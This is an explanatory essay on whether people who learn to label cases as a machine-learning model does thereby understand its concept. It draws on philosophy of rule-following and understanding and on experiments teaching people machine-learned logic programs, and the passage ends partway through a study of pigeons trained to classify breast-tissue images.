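# Does learning to classify as a model does show that a person understands its concept?

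## What label agreement can and cannot show

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories. It might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a scan of the back of an eye "healthy" or "diseased". Programmers usually supply many labeled examples instead of writing the sorting rule themselves, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels well. The trained model divides all possible inputs by the label it gives them, and that division is the model's concept. It may match an ordinary human category, or it may follow some mixture of edges, textures and brightness that nobody has named.

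People can learn to label cases as such a model does, and the usual experiment has three steps. First, participants take a pretest, labeling some cases before any instruction. The pretest matters because agreement can be high without any teaching. If the model labels nine cases in ten "yes", someone who always answers "yes" already agrees with it 90% of the time. Next, participants see examples with the model's labels, or explanations of those labels. When a computer chooses the examples or explanations so that a learner acquires a target distinction, the procedure is called machine teaching. Finally, participants label held-out cases, which come from the same source as the teaching cases but were not shown during teaching. The score is label agreement, the share of cases to which a person gives the same label as the model. A rise from 55% before teaching to 90% after it is good evidence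 that people learned something, but much weaker evidence about what they learned.

Some researchers care about the difference because they hope to learn from models instead of deploying them. A model that detects a disease better than specialists may respond to a sign they have missed. Teaching them that sign adds to medicine only if they understand it well enough to check it and build on it. Philosophers writing about AI have mostly discussed understanding that comes from explanations. Stuart suggests in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI* that this may be because older work on opaque computer simulations had already raised doubts about getting good new explanations from such systems.

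### Two rules that agree until the cases change

Suppose each case has two cues, x and y, both numbers between 0 and 1, such as the size of a spot and its darkness. The model labels a case "yes" whenever x + y is above 1. A learner, Ann, ignores y and answers "yes" whenever x is above 0.5. How often do Ann and the model agree?

How often Ann agrees with the model depends on where the cases come from. If the two cues always match, so that y equals x, then x + y is 2x, which is above 1 exactly when x is above 0.5. Ann therefore agrees with the model on every case, and more cases of this kind would not reveal the difference between her rule and the model's.

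If the cues are independent and uniform, every pair of values is equally likely, and the possible cases fill a square with sides of length 1. The model's boundary is the diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right, and Ann's is the vertical line through the middle. They disagree in the two triangles between these lines. In one, with corners (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), x is above 0.5 but the sum of x and y is below 1. In the other, x is below 0.5 but the sum is above 1. Each triangle has two sides of length 0.5 meeting at a right angle, so its area is 1/8. Together they cover a quarter of the square, so Ann and the model agree on 75% of cases. The disagreements cluster near Ann's boundary. At x = 0.9 she agrees with the model 90% of the time, but as x approaches 0.5 her agreement approaches 50%.

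Finally, suppose the cues trade off, so that y equals 1 − x plus a small random error, which is positive as often as negative. The sum x + y is then 1 plus that error, so whether it exceeds 1 doesn't depend on x, and Ann's agreement drops to about 50%.

Real collections of cases usually include some where the cues match and some where they are independent. If the cues match in 80% of cases, Ann agrees with the model on all of those and on three quarters of the rest. Her overall agreement is then 95%, which many experimenters would call a success.

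Label agreement can also rank learners in the wrong order. Another learner, Ben, has noticed that both cues count and adds them, but he sets his threshold too high, at 1.1. With matching cues spread evenly from 0 to 1, Ben is wrong whenever x lies between 0.5 and 0.55, so he scores 95% to Ann's 100%. With independent cues, Ben scores 90.5% and Ann 75%. When the cues trade off, Ben does no better than Ann, because every sum lies near 1 and none reaches his threshold. So a low score on unfamiliar cases does not prove that a learner has missed what matters.

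Ann hasn't seen the held-out cases before, but their cues match those in the teaching cases, so her rule works just as well on them. Transfer is success on cases that differ in kind from the teaching cases. To test for it, someone has to choose how the cases should differ, which requires some idea of the wrong rules a learner might have adopted.

### What sixty agreements establish

A perfect score on held-out cases still limits how often the learner is likely to disagree with the model. Suppose a learner labels 60 randomly drawn cases and agrees with the model on every one. If the learner's true rate of disagreement is p and the cases are independent draws, the probability of a perfect score is (1 − p)^60, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.049. A score of 60 out of 60 therefore puts the disagreement rate below about 5% with 95% confidence.

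In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the same arithmetic to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular disaster in the operating theatre and might conclude that it could not happen. If there are no events in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper 95% limit on the risk is about 3/n, a formula they credit to Hanley. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 60 cases without an event, the limit is 5%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 such cases. A learner who makes three errors in 60 cases can claim only that their true error rate is probably below about 12%.

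This rules out luck. If the cues were independent, it would also rule out Ann, whose chance of agreeing 60 times in a row would be about 3 in 100 million. But the limit applies only to cases from the same source as the 60. If the cues match in all of those cases, Ann gets 60 out of 60 every time and the 5% limit is valid, yet she is wrong on half of the cases in which the cues trade off. Adding more matching cases tightens the limit but doesn't reduce those errors.

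A milder version of this problem arises even when all the cases come from one source. Suppose the learner's rule and the model's give different labels on only 1 case in 100. Then 60 random draws have about a 55% chance of including none of those cases. If the rare cases are the dangerous ones, a disagreement rate under 5% is not very reassuring.

### Plus, quus and grue

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke drew a more radical form of this problem from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument and two generations of replies. In Kripke's example, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" the person has always meant quus, a function that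 gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke agrees that this suggestion is crazy, but every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as plus. The sceptic asks which fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus.

The natural answer is that the person learned a general rule, not a list of sums. Kripke's sceptic replies that the words of the rule are also open to a deviant reading. This bears on teaching experiments, because an experimenter who distrusts label agreement will probably ask the learner for an explicit rule: a description of the distinction in words or symbols that another person could follow. If the sceptic is right, the written rule is more evidence of the same finite kind, and it leaves the logical gap open. (In practice it may still be very good evidence.)

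Others say that the fact lies in the person's dispositions, in how he or she would answer if asked. This view faces three standard difficulties. First, some numbers are too long for any human brain, so the person would give no answer. Second, someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if dispositions fix meaning, this person is correctly computing some other function and has made no mistake. Third, how a person would answer doesn't settle how he or she should answer. Simon Blackburn replied to the first difficulty by pointing out that a glass is fragile even in places it will never reach. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could stay just as it is in those places, whereas a person adding such numbers would need a brain the size of the universe.

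The long-number problem hardly arises with two cues between 0 and 1, since an experimenter can ask Ann or Ben about almost any pair of values. But the problem about mistakes remains. Ben may have acquired a slightly different concept from the model's, or he may have acquired the model's concept and misjudged where the bar is. Even a complete record of his answers would fit both descriptions.

Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, responds to the puzzle by giving up the search for a fact about which rule someone follows. On his account, people say that Jones means addition when his answers agree with the community's often enough, especially in easy cases, and when his wrong answers look like slips in the usual procedure, unlike "5". This reply comes closest to making label agreement the standard, though it also considers the kind of mistake. Boghossian and others object that it defeats itself,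 because if there are no facts about which rule anyone follows, there are also no facts about whether anyone meets this standard. Some philosophers, including John McDowell, reject the puzzle because they hold that grasping a rule is not a matter of interpreting it and so needs no further fact to fix the interpretation.

David Lewis took seriously the naive reply that adding is going on in the same way when the numbers get big. He held that quadding is "worse by a disjunction" and so less eligible as what a person means. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness applies to both properties in the world and functions in arithmetic.

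Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for an older puzzle about predicting from evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined up to t is both green and grue. The evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, yet the two statements conflict about the first emerald found after t. Defining "grue" requires mentioning a time, but so does defining "green" for a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue if examined before t, green otherwise), so this is not a reason to reject "grue". Goodman argued that people rightly favour "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that they have used it in far more past predictions. Howard Kahane argued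 in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* that this does not solve the problem.

Ann's rule is much less contrived than quus. It contains no disjunction or date, and it is simpler than the model's rule. A learner who uses the usual tie-breakers, picking the simplest rule that fits the examples or the one with the most familiar words, will choose Ann's "x is large" over the model's "x and y together are large", particularly if there is an everyday word for x but not for the sum. This is likely to happen more often when the model's concept is less like anything people already talk about.

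The experimenter can also construct test cases now, whereas the gemologist can't inspect a post-t emerald ahead of time. For example, the experimenter can run the model on the pair (0.7, 0.2) and ask Ann to classify it. The model's label is "no", because the sum is 0.9, but Ann answers "yes". A test of this kind can decide between the model's concept and any rival rule that somebody has thought of, provided the two differ on some case that one can construct, so the sceptic can appeal only to rules that nobody has thought of.

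### Three views of what understanding takes

Suppose Ann learns from the pair (0.7, 0.2), starts adding the cues, and from then on agrees with the model on cases from every source. People who agree about all her answers can still disagree about whether she now understands the model's concept.

On the performance view, a person who learns to match the model's labels understands its concept, because understanding a distinction means being able to draw it reliably. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, used a related idea to define the strongest kind of machine learning, which requires a program to teach people something that improves their own performance. Psychologists face much the same choice when they ask whether sorting pictures is enough for an animal to have a concept.

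The philosopher most often cited for the view is Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case, and argued that practice comes before theory. A witty person can make good jokes and spot bad ones without being able to give a recipe for them, and people reasoned well before Aristotle wrote down any rules of reasoning. Ryle also argued that if acting intelligently always required considering a rule first, nobody could ever start, because considering a rule can itself be done well or badly and so would require considering another rule. In an earlier paper, he imagined a student who accepts an argument's premises, and accepts that if they are true the conclusion is true, but still cannot see that the conclusion follows. Giving the student more statements to accept would not help, so Ryle concluded that knowing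 a rule is knowing how to do something.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson reply to the regress argument that only intentional actions draw on know-how, and that a driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red without deliberately contemplating it. They hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, in which a person knows, of some way of doing a thing, that it is a way to do it. The standard counterexample is a person at the poolside who watches a swimmer and learns that *that* is a way to swim, but still cannot swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that a swimmer has this fact in mind in a special practical way, which critics find obscure. The case matters for a teaching experiment because a learner may likewise have a correct description of the model's concept and be unable to use it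 to sort examples.

Ryle's account fits poorly with the performance view. He wrote that a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but nobody calls either of them intelligent. To be intelligent is "not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them". Someone who applies criteria is ready to notice and correct a lapse, and to learn from other people's examples. Before her correction, Ann satisfied the model's criterion on every matching pair without applying it. On Ryle's account, it would count in her favour if, on seeing that (0.7, 0.2) is a "no", she started to wonder about y rather than taking the label for a misprint. An experimenter could observe that without asking her to put anything into words.

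On the reasons view, understanding a concept requires a person to sort accurately and to be able to state their reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) attributes to Linda Zagzebski the idea that understanding is transparent to the person who has it, in a way that knowledge need not be. The usual example is the chicken-sexer, who sorts day-old chicks into males and females but supposedly cannot cite any grounds. Most people will grant that such a worker knows the sex of a chick, but it sounds much odder to say that somebody understands the American Civil War and cannot explain anything about it.

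The evidence here is the verbal report, which is what a learner says about how he or she decides. If the report gives an explicit rule, the experimenter can measure its rule fidelity, which is how often the rule, followed exactly, gives the same label as the model or expert it describes. Ann's original rule, "yes if x is above 0.5", has a fidelity of 100% on matching cues, 75% on independent ones and about 50% when the cues trade off. Those figures equal her label agreement only because she follows her rule exactly, which real learners don't do. Someone may sort at 95% and offer a rule whose fidelity is 75%, in which case something besides the stated rule is guiding the choices. Often this is implicit knowledge, which guides a person's choices but which the person cannot put into words. Kirsh (2009), in *Knowledge, explicit vs implicit*, describes it as knowledge that nobody can elicit from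 its owner, and cites Michael Polanyi's remark that we usually know more than we can say. By that description, a learner's failure to state the rule when asked once doesn't show that the knowledge is implicit, because better questioning might elicit it. A learner can also recite the rule "add the cues and see whether they pass 1" but sort badly because he or she judges y poorly.

Verbal reports are also unreliable because people overrate their explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes work by the psychologist Frank Keil on people who believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly mistaken. Stephen Grimm holds that a person can understand something without being able to put it into words. The Civil War example may also be persuasive partly because the war has a rich vocabulary that any student of it will pick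 up, whereas a boundary between two kinds of image may have no vocabulary at all.

On the dependence view, understanding instead requires a grasp of what the label depends on, which a person shows by handling altered cases. The usual example is a car mechanic, who can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and say what a change to one part will do to the others. Grimm describes this ability as anticipating how changes in some parts of a system would, or would not, affect the rest. In the two-cue example, we could start from (0.7, 0.6), which both the model and Ann's old rule label "yes", and ask the person what happens if y falls to 0.2. The model's label changes to "no", then back to "yes" if x rises to 0.9. Someone who has grasped the dependence also knows which changes make no difference. Exchanging the two cues never alters the model's label, whereas Ann's old rule gives "yes" for (0.8, 0.3)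 and "no" for (0.3, 0.8).

Christoph Kelp has objected to all accounts of this type. He argues that a being who knew everything would surely understand everything, even if it never drew an inference or imagined a change. Defenders can reply that knowing every fact is not enough for understanding. Kareem Khalifa and Emily Sullivan instead doubt that the abilities in question are special to understanding. Sullivan points out that even knowing that a traffic light is red requires that you would have got the colour right if it had been different.

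There is also the practical objection that labeling altered cases is still labeling, so someone who holds the performance view can accept all these tests as measures of performance over a wider range. This seems largely right, and it narrows the disagreement to which cases should count. Altered cases test a learner where the label should change, even when such cases are rare in the source and would seldom appear in a random sample.

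On Alison Hills's account, understanding why something is so involves both giving reasons and handling altered cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* lists the six abilities she proposed in 2009. In her notation, p is the fact, q is the reason for it, and p′ and q′ are a similar fact and its reason. For the two-cue model, p could be that (0.7, 0.6) is labeled "yes" and q that its cues sum to more than 1. Then p′ could be that (0.7, 0.2) is labeled "no" and q′ that its cues sum to less than 1.

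| Ability | In the two-cue example |
| --- | --- |
| Follow another person's explanation of p | Follow someone who says that both cues count and the total decides |
| Explain p in one's own words | Say why (0.7, 0.6) is a "yes" |
| Conclude p from q | Learn that the sum is above 1 and answer "yes" |
| Conclude p′ from q′ | Learn that the altered sum is below 1 and answer "no" |
| Give q when told p | Told "yes", point to the sum |
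| Give q′ when told p′ | Told "no" for the altered pair, point to its lower sum |

A person who lacks any of the six abilities does not understand why p, though Hills allows that people have them to varying degrees and that some cases may require more. Accepting the right reason is far from enough. Hills gives the example of someone who believes, on another's word, that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but who has only a vague sense of how the two claims connect.

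A test on held-out cases directly tests at most two of the abilities in this table, the two that involve reaching a label from a reason, and only if the learner got the label from the sum. Ann's old rule gives the right label for (0.7, 0.6) without using the sum. The other abilities require the learner to follow, produce or recognise a reason, so a chicken-sexer who never errs but can explain nothing fails on them. It is debatable whether this shows that the chicken-sexer lacks understanding or that the list is a poor test of it. Hills was writing about understanding why things are so, mainly in moral questions, and her list applies to a concept only if understanding the concept means understanding why each case gets its label.

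Most of these philosophers agree that understanding comes in degrees, but Ann and Ben show why the percentage of labels a person matches does not measure those degrees. Jonathan Kvanvig proposes that a person can understand a subject while holding some false beliefs about it, as long as none of them is central. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that it remains unclear what makes a belief central. Still, Ann's mistake seems central and Ben's does not, because Ben is wrong only about where the threshold is, while Ann was wrong about what the label depends on, even when she scored 100% on matching cues.

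## Logic programs taught to people: comprehension defined as accuracy on new cases

The best experimental support for the performance view comes from experiments in which researchers teach people small computer programs and count how many new cases the learners then get right. This work builds on a 1988 paper in which Donald Michie set three criteria for machine learning. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also gives its hypotheses in symbolic form. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches the hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than someone who has only studied the data. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at Go, meets only the weak criterion.

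Michie's comparison with people who have only studied the data matters because people often learn from examples without help, and a teacher shouldn't get the credit for that. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) turned this comparison into a measurement. It defines a program's comprehensibility, for a given population, as the mean accuracy with which people from that population classify a random sample of new material from the program's domain, after studying the program briefly and without seeing it again. Unaided comprehension is the same mean for people who studied only examples. A machine meets the ultra-strong criterion if people who study the program it learned from those examples score higher than people who studied the examples alone.

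The idea of measuring comprehension by accuracy comes from school reading tests. A child reads a passage and answers questions about it, some of which require an inference, but does not have to explain how they read. The share of correct answers measures how well the child understood the passage.

### Running a program in one's head

Muggleton and colleagues work in inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning in which a system searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The output is text that a person can read. Here is a small program of this kind in the language Prolog:

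```
p1(A, B) :- father(A, B).
p1(A, B) :- mother(A, B).
p(A, C)  :- p1(A, B), p1(B, C).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and capital letters stand for any person. p1(A, B) is true if A is B's father or mother, and p(A, C) is true if p1(A, B) and p1(B, C) are both true for some B. Suppose John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother. To decide whether p(john, harry) is true, a reader looks for a B that makes both p1(john, B) and p1(B, harry) true. Mary does, because p1(john, mary) is true by the first line and p1(mary, harry) is true by the second, so the answer is "true".

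Many readers will have noticed that p1 means "parent" and p means "grandparent", but a reader can get the answer without noticing this. The helper p1 is an invented predicate, a relation that a learning system creates to make the program shorter. Without it, "grandparent" takes four rules and "great-grandparent" takes eight.

In April 2016, 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück studied programs for grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor alongside a family tree. All had taken a course in Prolog. For each program, they answered seven questions and tried to give the predicate it defined, p, a meaningful name. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother" and ordinary first names, while others saw q1 and q2 in place of the words and two-letter strings in place of the names. The program reappeared with the first question or the request for a name, so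 the test was slightly easier than "without seeing it again" suggests.

Familiar names helped. Scores were higher with them for all four relations, although the difference was statistically significant only for grandfather. Students who named the relation correctly also scored higher than those who gave a wrong name. (The table omits the few who gave none.)

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their mean score out of 7 | Students who named it wrongly | Their mean score out of 7 |
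| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 46 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 23 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 18 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 39 | 3.08 |

Muggleton and colleagues conclude that comprehending a program correlates with being able to name it. They grant that comprehension may help with naming rather than the reverse, since someone who finds the questions easy may also find the name more easily. Telling students to think of a name before answering did not raise their scores.

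The wrong names for grandparent were often too narrow, such as "grandfather" or "grandson". Suppose a student took the program to mean "grandfather" and applied that meaning consistently. The student would get two of the seven questions wrong. One asked whether p holds from Mary to Jo, and Mary is Jo's grandmother. The other asked who stands in the relation p to Bob, and the right answer included a grandmother as well as a grandfather. The student would get the other five right, and the 23 students who gave wrong names averaged 5.04 correct answers. They didn't all give this name, so the match may be a coincidence. But a score of about 70% is what we would expect from someone who consistently applies the wrong concept, as Ann did in the two-cue example.

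The grandfather row needs more caution. As printed, the version of the program that uses p1 makes p hold whenever A is a parent of C's father, which includes a father's mother and leaves out a mother's father. If students saw the program in that form, some of the 46 names counted as wrong may have come from people who read it carefully.

A second experiment, in December 2016, tested the ultra-strong criterion directly. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in made-up chemistry, and a system called Metagol learned the rules from a few labeled examples. The participants were again students who knew Prolog. The researchers asked 22 of the 43 to study the examples and write down the rule themselves. Thirteen tried and one succeeded. All 22 then took a seven-question test, saw Metagol's rules and took an equivalent test. The other 21 did an unrelated task, saw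 the rules and took the test once.

The student who had found the rule got full marks both times, and Muggleton and colleagues left that student out of the averages. The other 21 students in that group averaged 1.76 out of 7 from the examples alone and 5.24 after seeing the rules. Students who saw the rules without first working through the examples averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

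Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, later expressed the comparison as a formula for what they call the explanatory effect:

E_ex = C_ex − C

C_ex is the mean accuracy of people who studied an explanation based on the machine's program, and C is the mean accuracy of people who studied only the examples. The explanation's effect is C_ex − C, which is beneficial if positive and harmful if negative. For the chemistry problem, which used two separate groups, the effect was 4.33 − 1.76 = 2.57 questions out of seven.

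That is a big effect, but the low baseline exaggerates it. In the first experiment, five of the seven questions were true-or-false and two had four possible answers, and all seven also offered "don't know". Someone who guessed every time would average 3 correct answers. If the chemistry test had the same options, a mean of 1.76 suggests that many students chose "don't know" instead of guessing. Students who saw the rules straight away averaged about 1.3 more correct answers than they would have by guessing.

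The experiment also compared people who had been told the rule with people who had mostly failed to find it, and students who can read Prolog should do better with the rule than without it. Still, the result shows that people can apply some concepts fairly well after reading a definition, even when they can hardly ever work them out from a few examples, and that a machine can supply the definition.

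### Correct explanations that made people worse

Ai and colleagues then moved from classification to games and found that a correct explanation can do harm. Their system, MIPlain, learned rules for winning noughts and crosses. Three trials with that game showed no consistent effect. They attributed this to adults knowing the game too well and middle-school pupils having too much to take in, so they disguised it as the Island Game. Players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Every position matches one in noughts and crosses, but the layout hides this.

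MIPlain's rules rely on pairs. A player has a pair when they hold two of the three territories needed to win and the third is still free. To win in two moves, a player should make a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none. To win in three, the player should make one pair so that, after the opponent blocks it, the player can use the two-move rule.

Online participants chose a move for each of 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then repeated the original 15, rotated and flipped. During training, everyone saw which moves were right, and one group also saw explanations, in words and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules. The analysis covered 58 people with middling initial scores, 29 in each group. On two-move wins, the people who saw explanations had higher final scores than those who didn't (p = 0.028). On one-move wins there was no difference. On three-move wins,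 the two groups started with similar scores and the explanations made people worse (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues account for this with what they call a cognitive window, which has two limits. One concerns how many rules a learner would have to search through to find the right one. They estimate the number of possible programs as

m^n × p^((1 + j)n)

where n is the number of rules in the program, m is the number of templates for a rule, p is the number of basic predicates and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. In the Island Game m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each extra rule multiplies the possibilities by 32. A program of four rules is one of about a million, while the three-move strategy, with seven, is one of about 34 billion. Beyond some size, they predict that an explanation will do harm because people absorb only part of it. The other limit concerns the work of applying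 the rule. If that takes as much effort as solving the problem directly, the explanation won't help. A one-move win is an example, because the player has only to spot it.

The account fits all three results, but the study is a weak test of it. Ai and colleagues set the limit at two rules for the online sample and four for a small group of students, based on how much of the three-move strategy these same participants managed to describe. Fixing the limits in advance would have made them more convincing.

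Thirty of the online participants wrote down the strategy behind some of their moves, and the researchers graded each answer from 0 to 4, with 3 or 4 counting as high quality. For two-move wins, 2 of the 37 answers from people who had seen explanations were high quality, compared with 1 of 33 from the others. No answers for three-move wins were high quality. The researchers gave priority to wrong or hesitant moves when choosing which ones to ask about, so these figures probably understate how well people could describe the strategy. Even so, the explanations improved play on two-move wins but produced hardly any good descriptions of the strategy. On the performance view, this doesn't count against the players' understanding, but on the reasons view most of them hadn't understood the strategy.

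In a later study, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught merge sort to people with no programming background and varied the order of the lessons. Merge sort sorts a long list by merging shorter lists that are already in order. People who learned to merge before they learned to sort did better than people who learned in the opposite order, and some of them rediscovered for themselves how to divide the problem and combine the parts. Explanations based on the machine's rules also helped people adapt their strategies and perform better. A strategy that someone works out for a new task is better evidence of understanding than another correct answer to a familiar kind of question.

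### A strategy for finding faults

The most demanding trial in this series also had the least encouraging results. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could learn a general strategy from explanations written by language models and apply it in other domains.

The strategy is for choosing which test to run first when something is broken. Participants saw an electrical circuit with one faulty gate and a bulb that should have been on. They could add power at one point and see whether the bulb lit, which would rule out some of the gates. With eight equally likely faults, a test that splits them four and four yields 1 bit of information, a split of two and six yields 0.81 bits, and a split of one and seven yields 0.54. The best test is therefore the one that comes closest to halving the possibilities. Participants were scored on how much information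 their chosen test yielded, with the best available test scoring 1.

A logic-learning system called Hopper learned five short programs for this strategy from a single circuit. Two language models trained on code described the programs in plain English, and another model turned the descriptions into an explanation. Three models graded the results. The researchers picked the final texts by hand from the top quarter, putting correctness ahead of the grade.

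The study recruited 150 people online and excluded six for taking too long. Of the remaining 144 people, 40 learned from feedback alone, 62 also received the machine-written explanations, and 42 received short explanations by human experts instead. All the teaching used circuits. The test had five problems on circuits, five on finding a clog in a system of water pipes, and five on finding a number in an ordered list. Halving the possibilities works in all three domains, so the ten problems on pipes and lists tested transfer as well as learning.

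In their preregistered main analysis, Ai and colleagues found no significant difference between the three groups on circuits (p = 0.32), water flow (p = 0.85) or list search (p = 0.41). Neither the expert explanations nor the machine-written ones produced a significant benefit. The trial could have missed a smaller benefit, because with about 40 people in each of the smaller groups it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more. But the result doesn't support the claim that the system met Michie's ultra-strong criterion, and it showed no benefit on circuits that could have transferred.

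The positive findings come from exploratory analyses in which the researchers afterwards grouped people by their performance on the first trial. Among the 56 who did well, those given expert explanations scored higher on circuits than those given feedback alone (p = 0.046) or machine-written explanations (p = 0.038). Both differences were large, at about one standard deviation. The machine-written explanations gave no advantage over feedback alone.

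When people were also divided by reading time, strong starters who read slowly did better on list search with expert explanations. On water flow, a similar advantage appeared among strong starters who read quickly, but only on the harder problems, where the comparison with feedback alone just missed significance (p = 0.052). It is hard to see why slow reading should matter in one domain and quick reading in the other, and with enough subgroups some differences will appear by chance. The explanations may also already have affected who counted as a strong starter, if the "first trial" was the first of the 15 test problems, all of which came after the teaching.

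The model judges rated the machine-written texts much more highly than the learners' results justified. They preferred them to texts from a language model working without the coding models' descriptions, and to the hand-written templates from the earlier game and sorting studies. They used the experts' circuit explanations as a reference for grading, rather than rating the two kinds of text used in the trial against each other. They could also miss serious mistakes, giving an 8, a 6 and a 9 to one explanation that split the circuit wrongly.

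Ai and colleagues suspect that the machine-written texts were too complicated for the task. The last step is choosing a test. The expert text covers this step in three sentences, with the instruction to pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The machine-written text introduces four named strategies and then applies them in five numbered steps.

The machine-written text may have a problem besides its length. At least on a literal reading, it gives the wrong split in a simple circuit, though it was one of the explanations that the researchers chose for their correctness. Suppose gates 1 and 2 both feed gate 3, which needs current from both, and the test adds power just after gate 1. If the bulb lights, gate 1 must be faulty, so the correct split is gate 1 against all the others. The expert text leads to this split because it groups the gates whose outgoing paths all lead to the test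 point. A reader who followed the machine-written text would instead group the gates that rely solely on the test point for power, and there are none, because gate 3 also needs gate 2.

### Is running the rule enough?

These experiments needed a definition that measures comprehension as a number. Researchers can then compare two explanations of the same concept, or the same explanation in two populations, and the results can contradict what they expected. If they had only asked a panel of readers whether the three-move explanation was clear, the readers might well have said yes, and nobody would have found out that it made players worse.

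One objection is that a person can memorise a program and execute it without seeing why it works. The strength of this objection depends on what the program is for. The grandparent program defines the relation, so there is little to understand about why it works. Someone who can apply it to any family has arguably grasped the concept, even if they never think of the word "grandparent".

A strategy is different, because it works for a reason that the rule leaves out. Having two pairs wins the Island Game because the opponent can block only one of them. The researchers' grading scheme reflects this distinction. Participants could earn a 3 by describing both parts of the rule correctly and in order, but had to explain why the move was good to earn a 4. If the game were changed so that the opponent could occupy two territories per turn, a player who knew the reason would realise that two pairs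 were no longer enough, while one who had only memorised the rule would keep making two pairs and losing. The 2018 definition cannot distinguish these players, because it samples new material from the program's own domain, which does not include the altered game.

Averaging also hides differences between people. Comprehensibility is measured for a program across a population, so a value of 75% may mean that everyone gets three quarters of the cases right, or that three quarters of the people get every case right and the rest get none. In the chemistry experiment, the students who saw the rules straight away averaged 4.33 out of 7 with a standard deviation of 2.39, so some of them probably applied the rules almost perfectly while others could hardly use them. A teacher can use the mean to choose an explanation, but it is a poor guide to whether a given student has understood.

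A defender of the definition can reply that it already rules out memorisation, since memorised labels don't help with new cases. A person who can apply the rule to any case in the domain has learned something general. If critics think such a person still doesn't understand why two pairs win, researchers can add the altered Island Game to the test, since choosing a move in it is still performance.

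King (2026), whose work includes the robot scientists Adam and Eve, makes a version of this reply in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* while discussing how people should judge machines that do science. King endorses Michie's ultra-strong criterion and credits Muggleton and colleagues with the first demonstration of it. The argument for testing performance is that language models can produce persuasive explanations that don't reflect how they reached their conclusions, so fluency doesn't show whether an explanation is good. In the 2025 trial, for example, the texts that pleased the judges did not measurably help the learners.

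But King requires much more than accuracy on new cases. In the strongest version of the test, scientists taught by the machine can solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that they couldn't before. The 2018 students answered seven questions of the kind their rules were written to settle, which is much less demanding. King also holds that successful prediction is necessary for deep scientific understanding but not sufficient, because a model may be relying on an accidental regularity that cases from the same source will never expose. This point about neural networks applies equally to a student who has learned a rule from one. To design an experiment that would expose such a regularity, the student has to know what the label depends on and where the rule might fail. So King's version of the performance test requires much the same evidence as the dependence view.

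## Pigeons that read medical images: discrimination without a concept?

King's version of the performance test suits learners who can design experiments, which pigeons can't do. They also can't read or state a rule, so an experimenter has to judge what they have learned by how they sort cases. If sorting new cases accurately is enough for having a concept, pigeons have some surprising concepts.

In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) taught pigeons to tell malignant from benign breast tissue in images. The labels came from medical diagnoses rather than a trained model, but the question is still what accurate sorting shows about the learner.

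### Cancer slides and food pellets

Each slightly hungry bird worked in a box with a touchscreen. It pecked a white square to bring up a picture, pecked the picture several times, and then chose a blue or a yellow button. The right choice earned a food pellet. After a wrong choice, the bird got no food and saw the same picture again until it chose correctly.

Four pigeons began with 24 color pictures of tissue at low magnification, half of them showing malignancy, and saw each one six times a day. In 15 days their accuracy rose from 50% (chance) to 85%. After five more days with rotated and flipped copies, the researchers mixed in 24 new pictures. They rewarded every answer to these, right or wrong, so the birds couldn't learn the correct labels during the test. The birds did almost as well on the new pictures as on the old ones, and the result was the same at two higher magnifications after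 training on each.

The malignant slides tended to be darker and have more contrast, so the birds might have been judging little more than brightness and contrast. Levenson and colleagues therefore gave four other birds pictures in a single purplish hue, with brightness and contrast evened out. These birds learned their training pictures just as well but did worse on new ones. Color and brightness probably helped the first group with new slides, but the second group must have used something else, such as the texture of the tissue.

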